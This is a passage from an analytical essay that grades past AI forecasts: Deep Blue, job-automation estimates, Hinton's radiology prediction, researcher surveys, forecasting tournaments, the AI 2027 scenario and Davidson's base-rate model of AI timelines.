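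Muehlhauser has a different complaint, that the collection's compilers may have found the forecasts their own circle was reading. He sorted 65 forecasts from a version of the collection and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews of 2011 and 2012. The compilers worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one of the institute's founders belonged to the group of futurists. Researchers with friends in machine learning might have found different forecasts.

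### Chess without general intelligence

Deep Blue's victory came later than predicted, and it also showed that people had been wrong about what kind of machine would become chess champion. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history saying that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human intellect. They expected to find general principles of intelligence in chess and apply them elsewhere.

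Simon's own chess programs followed this plan. He told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, so a program he helped write in the 1960s never looked at more than 100 either. It found many of the brilliant checkmates in chess books. Deep Blue, by contrast, could examine about 200 million positions a second. *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, in Scientific American, describes a search of about 20 billion moves in a game against Kasparov. The search covered every possible move up to 12 ply, or six moves by each player, and followed some lines further.

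Even at that speed, it could not try every line of play. With 20 choices at each turn, 12 ply would mean 20¹², or about 4,000 trillion, lines. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip replies that cannot change its decision. Such methods reduced the average number of choices to perhaps four or five, according to *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997). At 4.5 choices, 12 ply means about 70 million lines.

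Simon and Seirawan objected to crediting Deep Blue's win to speed alone. They pointed out that the team's grandmaster adviser and one of its programmers both claimed important advances in the machine's knowledge of chess during the year before the win. It is fair to say that Deep Blue won largely by search but needed human knowledge to judge the positions it reached.

Deep Blue was not useful for much except chess. *AI as Sport* (1997), a review by John McCarthy, describes its win as the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort. He complained that builders of chess machines had behaved like geneticists who gave up studying fruit flies and bred them for races. Under the classifying rule, the prediction of a computer champion was an error of quantity. The belief that building such a computer would also produce general intelligence was an error of kind, about form and effects, and more time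 would not have made it true. Someone who treated chess as an early warning of human-level AI would have raised the alarm far too soon, in 1997.

Other hard tests may turn out differently from chess. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) quotes a mathematician who compared the Navier–Stokes proof to Deep Blue's victory. The comparison fits the shock to the profession better than it fits the technology. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the recent progress in mathematics that NPR describes came from large language models, which people also use to write letters and computer programs.

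### Which jobs would go first

Predictions about jobs depend on which tasks machines will learn, in what order, and how employers will respond. The best-known, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Machine-learning researchers at a workshop helped Frey and Osborne label 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using nine measures of what each job demands, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They classed an occupation as "high risk" if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70 per cent. They were estimating what would be technically possible, and explicitly did not predict how many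 jobs would disappear.

The estimate depended heavily on the method. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for people with the same job title doing different tasks, and estimated that 9 per cent of jobs in 21 rich countries were at high risk.

Frey and Osborne's ranking has held up less well than their total. They assumed that originality would protect a job, so their model gave writers a 4 per cent chance of automation, mathematicians 5 per cent and graphic designers 8 per cent, but dishwashers 77 per cent and roofers 90. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model could help a worker finish it in half the time. When they included other software built on the model, their human raters judged every task of writers and mathematicians to be exposed, but none of a dishwasher's.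 Exposure is not the same as automation, since a writer who works twice as fast may keep her job. But the order is nearly the reverse of the 2013 one, and on rough physical work Simon's guess of 1960 was better than those of Frey and Osborne's workshop and model.

Among routine jobs, Frey and Osborne's model gave telemarketers a 99 per cent chance of automation, and their number in the United States has since fallen by more than half. It gave accountants 94 per cent, but their number has grown. Frey and Osborne's forecast covers two decades, to 2033, so nobody can yet call the date wrong. Their error so far is one of kind, because they misjudged what people would use AI for.

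### The dispute over young workers

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, economists have argued about whether such systems are already reducing employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the strongest evidence that they are, using payroll records from the American company ADP. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

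Critics offer other causes. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology firms that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring, which hurts beginners first. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule these out by comparing workers within the same firm and repeating the analysis without technology companies, and the gap remained. That weakens the alternative explanations but doesn't eliminate them, because a firm can cut junior office jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

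Other studies have found little effect of AI on jobs. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. In March 2026 economists at the AI company Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, but they did find some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

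These results can all be true. Suppose young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of the workforce, and 13 per cent of them lose their jobs. Total employment then falls by 0.02 × 0.13, or about 0.3 per cent, which would be hard to see in national figures. On the evidence up to early 2026, the mass unemployment that had been forecast had not occurred, and the forecast that AI would make it harder to start a career in some professions looked plausible but unproven.

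### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples, and it had recently made computers much better at recognising pictures.

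Hinton was right that computers would become useful for reading medical images. By mid-2025 American regulators had authorised more than 900 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of all their authorisations for medical AI. Most do one narrow job, such as spotting a bleed in the brain, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. A few do more, such as a Lithuanian company's software that gained European approval in 2022 to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

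The best test of such software is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial's AI group, software scored each scan for risk. Only the riskiest went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. This cut readings by 44 per cent, and the radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers. In the final results, published in January 2026, slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). In this task a radiologist with software did better than two radiologists without it, but nobody tested the software alone.

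The number of radiologists has not fallen. In 2023, about 37,500 were treating patients under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, and a research institute funded by the profession expects about 47,000 by 2055. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses hundreds of AI models, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016. That year American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in the specialty, according to the magazine *Works in Progress*, and radiologists' average pay was 48 per cent higher than in 2015.

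One reason is that besides reading images, radiologists choose and supervise scans, talk to other doctors and patients, and teach. In one study, reading took up only 36 per cent of their time. Software that halved reading time would free 18 per cent of their hours, which a 22 per cent increase in scans would fill (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). Scans have become more common as they have become faster and the population has aged. Rules on liability and insurance also usually require a doctor to sign the report.

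Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the technical half of his forecast, since his ten years end in November 2026 and software already matches specialists on some narrow tasks. But he had also given advice about training radiologists, which assumed that hospitals would need fewer of them. So far hospitals have needed more, which makes this part of the forecast an error of kind. A hospital that took his advice in 2016 would have started to run short of new radiologists in the early 2020s, when almost everyone else was trying to hire them.

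## AI surveys and tournaments checked against results

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was one man's opinion, and nine years later he had to explain what he had meant by it. Since 2016, researchers have collected AI forecasts that are easier to check. They ask hundreds or thousands of people, so the results depend less on who happened to speak up. They also ask for probabilities, which distinguish forecasters who thought an event unlikely from those who ruled it out. In a **forecasting tournament**, the organisers also write resolution criteria in advance and score everyone on the outcomes. The dates for many of these forecasts have now passed.

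### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known series of surveys. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and has kept the questions nearly identical, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

The most quoted question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the surveys' version of **human-level AI**. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A separate question asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

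Grace's group did not publish the results of the 2024 round until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. Each date below is the year by which the respondents' combined forecast put the chance of the event at 50 per cent.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
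| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. If they had kept their original forecast of 2061, the wait would have fallen only to 37 years, so most of the drop came from a change of opinion.

The two questions are almost the same, since a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Yet the answers were 77 years apart in 2016 and still 56 years apart in 2024, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why. Many respondents work on narrow problems such as computer vision and may never have thought about either question. If so, a small change in wording could change their answers a lot.

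The sample has limits too. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round and received 2,052 replies, but dropped some of them because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on. The respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

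### Essays, laundry and Angry Birds

Nobody can grade the forecast for 2042 yet, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review by the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander, compared the dates forecast in the first two survey rounds with what had happened. The table gives some of his cases and adds a later result for the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students.

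| Task | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
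| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2025, on a past paper |

By Alexander's count, the experts surveyed in 2016 expected six tasks too soon and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90 per cent range. He warns that it is hard to say exactly when AI first managed a task. Two of the six tasks he counts as early, transcribing speech and modelling a scene from video, are listed as unachieved in another of his tables. Still, the 2016 forecasts show no clear tendency to be too early or too late.

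The 2022 forecasts look much worse, with nine tasks achieved earlier than forecast and none later. The comparison is partly unfair, because Alexander was writing in June 2023 and the earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no task could have been late yet. A more serious problem is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when the experts were surveyed. For example, a program called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, managed five more tasks that the experts had expected to be four to ten years away.

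Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. If they did only that, the expected dates would have been six years later in the second survey than in the first, whereas keeping to their original dates would have produced no change. The expected date for the median task moved by three years.

The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In 2016 they expected AI to master laundry about thirty years before the Putnam mathematics competition. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student had scored 90. The experts were far too pessimistic about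 mathematics and too optimistic about laundry, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Metaculus is a website where people forecast the answers to thousands of questions and see how well they did. It combines their answers into a single forecast that gives more weight to people with better records. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament there on AI progress, with 111 questions about outcomes between six months and more than six years away.

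Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of values. If forecasters are unbiased, the true value should fall above the middle of their forecasts about as often as below it. Prieto found no sign of bias across the questions as a whole.

Overall, errors in opposite directions roughly balanced out. AI systems improved faster than forecast on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. But computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly below forecast, but chance could explain the difference.

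This is consistent with AI improving quickly on tests while its effects lag behind, but Prieto doubted that the other measures reflected those effects well. The computing questions included the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, not AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

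The tournament's forecasts were only a little better than guessing. About 70 per cent beat a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the possible range. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type, even though the tournament offered prize money. Prieto couldn't tell whether the questions were harder or the forecasters had put in less effort.

### Superforecasters and the mathematics olympiad

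The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger test in 2022. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity and about nearer events whose outcomes it could check. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI or other risks. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

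The superforecasters and specialists were less accurate about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025 and the specialists 8.6 per cent, so the result favours the specialists' forecast by a factor of almost four. None of the AI systems solved the sixth and hardest problem that year. In July 2026 several got a perfect score of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of their own predictions.

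These four misses are all in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be. Rapid improvement in large language models explains all of them, so anyone who didn't foresee it in 2022 would have got all four wrong.

In 2025 the FRI set up a permanent panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what leaders of AI companies were predicting. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stands, this happened within a year of the forecast. That would be consistent with the forecast, but anyone who had thought a solution was likely to come as early as 2026 would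 have put the chance by 2040 much higher.

The panel also forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. When researchers released it in June 2025, no model they tested solved any of the hard problems on the first attempt. The panel's median forecasts in early 2026 were low, though a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The final accuracy of the 2030 forecasts is not yet known.

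The panel also predicted when AI would become better at forecasting than people. The FRI's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's February 2026 summary, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that the full report was very different from the summary.

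*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the FRI announced in July that AI had probably drawn level. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The winner among hundreds of entrants is bound to have been partly lucky, so a contest between teams is a better test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20. AI has therefore caught up with skilled people but not clearly passed them, and the forecast of 2028 remains open.

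Forecasts over shorter periods have not been consistently too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey that asked respondents to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecasts were about right for research engineering and very hard mathematics, and fairly close for operating a computer and fixing software. They were much too low only on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where they missed by 20 percentage points. Some respondents had apparently relied on their sense that the challenges were hard and had not extended the existing trend in scores.

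### Slower than *AI 2027*, then faster

People who expected very rapid progress have erred in the other direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superhuman by the end of the year. The group included many dated numbers so that it could check the scenario later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, concluded that the measured quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months of progress the scenario placed between its publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65). The AI takeover of research would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

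The 65 per cent combines some very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annual revenue ran at about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI can complete had grown at 66 per cent of the predicted pace, according to a graph the authors had published. That graph contained an error, and against a corrected curve the figure was 104 per cent.

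The authors graded their own predictions and, averaging by category, put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given about 75 per cent, and in July 2026 they added that newer data also pointed to about 75 per cent. By either figure, progress was slower than they had predicted, which was an error of quantity.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the three moved their dates slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

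On 10 November they changed their minds much more sharply. Five days earlier METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had published a study of AI development at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's main finding, that scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

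From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development.

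METR's estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. On the other hand, METR's team had no stake in the scenario, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

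The November estimate covers one quantity at one company in 2026, so it doesn't overturn the February grades, which covered many quantities in 2025. But with that estimate, "slower than *AI 2027*" no longer describes every part of the scenario.

### A video game from 1984

Written criteria make a forecast easier to judge, but they can contain an error of kind, because their author has to guess what form the technology will take. Metaculus has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. The question resolves when developers demonstrate, or credibly state, that a single system can do all of the following:

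- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90 per cent on a test of interpreting ambiguous sentences;
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

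The system must also be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game.

These tests suit a machine that learns each skill from a little practice. The general systems that arrived learned from enormous amounts of text, which almost certainly included more than ten SAT exams. The ten-exam limit stops a system from passing by memorising old exams, but it could also disqualify a broadly capable model, even one with a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019.

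During 2025 the median forecast for this question was around 2027. By 26 July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, although AI systems had improved on almost every benchmark in that time. The old tests may partly explain the later date, because developers have little commercial reason to keep SAT exams out of a model's training data or to time it at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Alexander quotes a leading Metaculus forecaster who said in 2022 that he worried less about whether an AI could pass the tests than about whether anyone would run them all.

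A forecaster's median date can move later just because nobody has announced a pass. Suppose she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of an announcement each month. The chance of no announcement in 23 months is then 0.97²³, or about one half, so her median is about 23 months away. If a year passes without an announcement and she still thinks the monthly chance is 3 per cent, her median is again about 23 months away. That is a year later than her original date, although she has not changed her mind about AI.

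The tests cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasters knew about them in 2025 too. Some may have become more cautious about AI in general, as the *AI 2027* team did for a time. Metaculus also has a harder question, which requires a robot to assemble a model car. Its median in July 2026 was October 2032. Up to 2023 the medians for the two questions had moved roughly together, which suggested to Alexander that forecasters were responding to overall AI progress rather than the particular tests. Without knowing forecasters' reasons, we can't say how much of the recent delay comes from the criteria.

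Dropping specific tests creates a different problem, because experts can then disagree about whether a forecast has already come true. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that defined general AI broadly, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In the poll, 22.3 per cent thought general AI already existed, while others thought it was decades away or impossible.

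The FRI tried to avoid both problems by letting its panel decide. For broad scenarios, it asked members what share of the panel would later say that a scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress by 2030 was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can differ widely from the probability, because someone certain that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

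### From test scores to work

Almost all graded AI forecasts concern what AI can do in tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this capability from deployment, meaning the use of these systems, and from the changes in society that follow.

| What people forecast | How much has come due | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
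| Benchmark and contest scores | A great deal | Often too low when made in 2022, closer for the end of 2025 |
| AI companies' revenue | A little | Too low for 2025 |
| Use of AI agents | A little | *AI 2027* right about slow early uptake |
| Automation of whole occupations | Almost nothing | None |

Economic forecasts can also be too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters in the survey Epoch AI reviewed expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies took in during 2025. But revenue measures what customers pay, and a company can pay for software long before the software changes how its employees work.

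The use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, has varied greatly between fields. *AI 2027* predicted that personal assistants would struggle to find users in 2025 while programming agents began to transform their profession, and its authors consider both predictions broadly correct. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees. Web browsers with built-in agents found few regular users, and a shopping service that OpenAI tested with the retailer Walmart did poorly, although about half the users of Walmart's own app had tried its built-in assistant. By contrast, Anthropic's programming agent was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by April 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

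In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander forecasts the length of the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of office and other knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of lasting less than three years and a 50 per cent chance of lasting less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became useful there, though AI has so far spread faster. Nobody can score his forecast until AI reaches the 90 per cent threshold.

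Forecasts of employment can be checked sooner. The FRI's panel forecast, for 2026, 2030 and 2040, what share of new employees at 15 large technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The median expert expected the share to stay close to its current low level, and some panel members gave AI as a reason. The institute can grade the 2026 forecast once it has that year's hiring figures, but they will show only whether the panel predicted the share correctly, not whether AI was the cause.

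## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Nobody can yet check forecasts of **transformative AI**, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so people judge how far to trust them by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. Some conclude that we should trust forecasts of human-level AI less because the old ones failed, while others think the lesson depends on which old forecasts we choose for comparison. Some advise forecasters to predict what machines will do but not how they will do it. Others doubt that anyone can see far enough ahead to be confident.

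### Seventy years without success

Nobody has built human-level AI, and everyone who predicted that it would exist by now was mistaken. These two facts support different conclusions, but the argument that the current dates are also wrong relies on both.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calculated how far the lack of success alone should lower our expectations. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who hears once a year how much effort researchers are making and that they have not succeeded. Success means a program that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human, for no more money.

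The simplest way to work out what that person should believe is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If all we know about an event is that it failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1 / (n + 2) in the next one. Counting each year of AI research as a trial, 64 years without success give a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20 per cent by 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given researchers a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year and 91 per cent in their first ten. Those odds are more optimistic than even Herbert Simon's forecast, which allowed twenty years.

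Davidson therefore lets the person start with a lower yearly chance, 1 in N. After n years of failure it becomes:

chance next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number v measures how firmly the person held the original estimate. Davidson usually sets it to 1, and his central value for N is 300. Seventy years without success then reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, and the chance of success within ten years from 3.2 to 2.6 per cent. The change is small because someone who starts at 1 in 300 already puts the chance of no success in the first seventy years at 81 per cent.

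| Yearly chance in 1956 | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Reduction | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 97% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 58% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 41% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 7% | 0.9% |

Past failures to build human-level AI should greatly lower an optimist's expectations but barely change a pessimist's. If two people disagree about it now, they probably had different views of its difficulty before they considered those failures.

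This result depends on v as well as N. A low v represents the belief, held in 1956, that human-level AI would almost certainly be either fairly easy or extremely hard. Given that belief, seventy years of failure are good evidence that it is extremely hard. With v at 0.1, they lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000. Davidson thinks so large a change is unreasonable, because nobody in 1956 had grounds for such a confident belief.

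A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building human-level AI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson admits that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the two kinds agreed to within a factor of two. That is a fair defense of the model's form, but the commenter is right that we can't determine N from observation.

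A more serious limitation is that the person in isolation never learns what AI can do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were still far from human level. AI has improved so much since then that the same omission could now make the estimates too low.

If a forecaster has no skill, we should ignore his forecast and keep the estimate we would have made without it. Suppose we would give human-level AI a 20 per cent chance by 2045, and a panel with a worthless record gives it 60 per cent. We should stay at 20 per cent. Going down to 5 would be justified only if such forecasters had reliably overestimated progress, and they haven't. The founders of the field expected too much too soon, but many forecasts made in 2022 were too cautious.

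Sceptics also complain that the forecast date keeps moving later. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* notes that the forecast on Metaculus slipped from 2030 to 2033 in one year, and recommends rethinking the question from the beginning when forecasts are repeatedly delayed. That is sensible advice, but forecasts have also moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys brought theirs forward by more than a decade.

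In 2016, Muehlhauser suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may name a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date seems to require a clear path to the technology and a later one sounds overconfident. His own 70 per cent range for human-level AI was 10 to 120 years. Past failed forecasts give us reason to use a wide range like this, but not to move the whole range later.

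### Which past cases count

In the graded archives, forecasts about computing did unusually well, and forecasts about technology's effects on society did badly. A forecast of transformative AI can count as either, so people can choose the category that supports what they want to believe.

A forecast of transformative AI claims both that machines will be able to do certain things and that society will change as a result. We can compare each claim with its own class of past forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

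Dividing the forecast doesn't settle the matter, though, since there are still many classes to choose from for each claim. Davidson considered four when he chose his starting chance:

| Reference class | Yearly chance it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most informative |
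| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

He had the best data for the mathematical conjectures, but he doubted that proving one resembles building human-level AI. For the class he considered most relevant, he had a list of 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list included only successes, so he adjusted his cautious estimate to allow for the selection effect.

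The forecast depends heavily on the starting chance. A starting chance of 1 in 50 gives human-level AI a 12 per cent chance by 2036, and 1 in 3,000 gives it about 0.5 per cent. The forecast also depends on the year from which we count failures. People have tried to save themselves work since ancient times, so a critic could count from 5000 BC, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Davidson replies that a year in the Bronze Age should count for much less than a year in the twentieth century, because technology changed so little then. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate rises to about 3 per cent.

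Davidson can also raise the estimate by counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown quickly, so a decade now contains many more "trials" than it used to. The first method gives a central estimate of 8 per cent by 2036, and the second gives 15 per cent. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines these approaches, is about 8 per cent, but he considers anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

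The range is wide, but none of the classes justifies being almost certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2036, or treating its arrival by then as practically impossible. Anyone who holds either view needs evidence about AI itself, such as test results or an argument that current methods cannot go much further.

### What machines will do and how they will do it

Many errors of kind were about the form a technology would take, as when people expected a robot butler and got a dishwasher. Muehlhauser advises forecasters to predict what machines will be able to do rather than how they will do it. He argues that the risks and benefits of AI depend mostly on what it can do, and that the economic incentives to achieve a capability are stronger than the incentives to achieve it in one particular way. It is easier to predict how much computing a given sum will buy in 20 years than how the computer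 will be designed.

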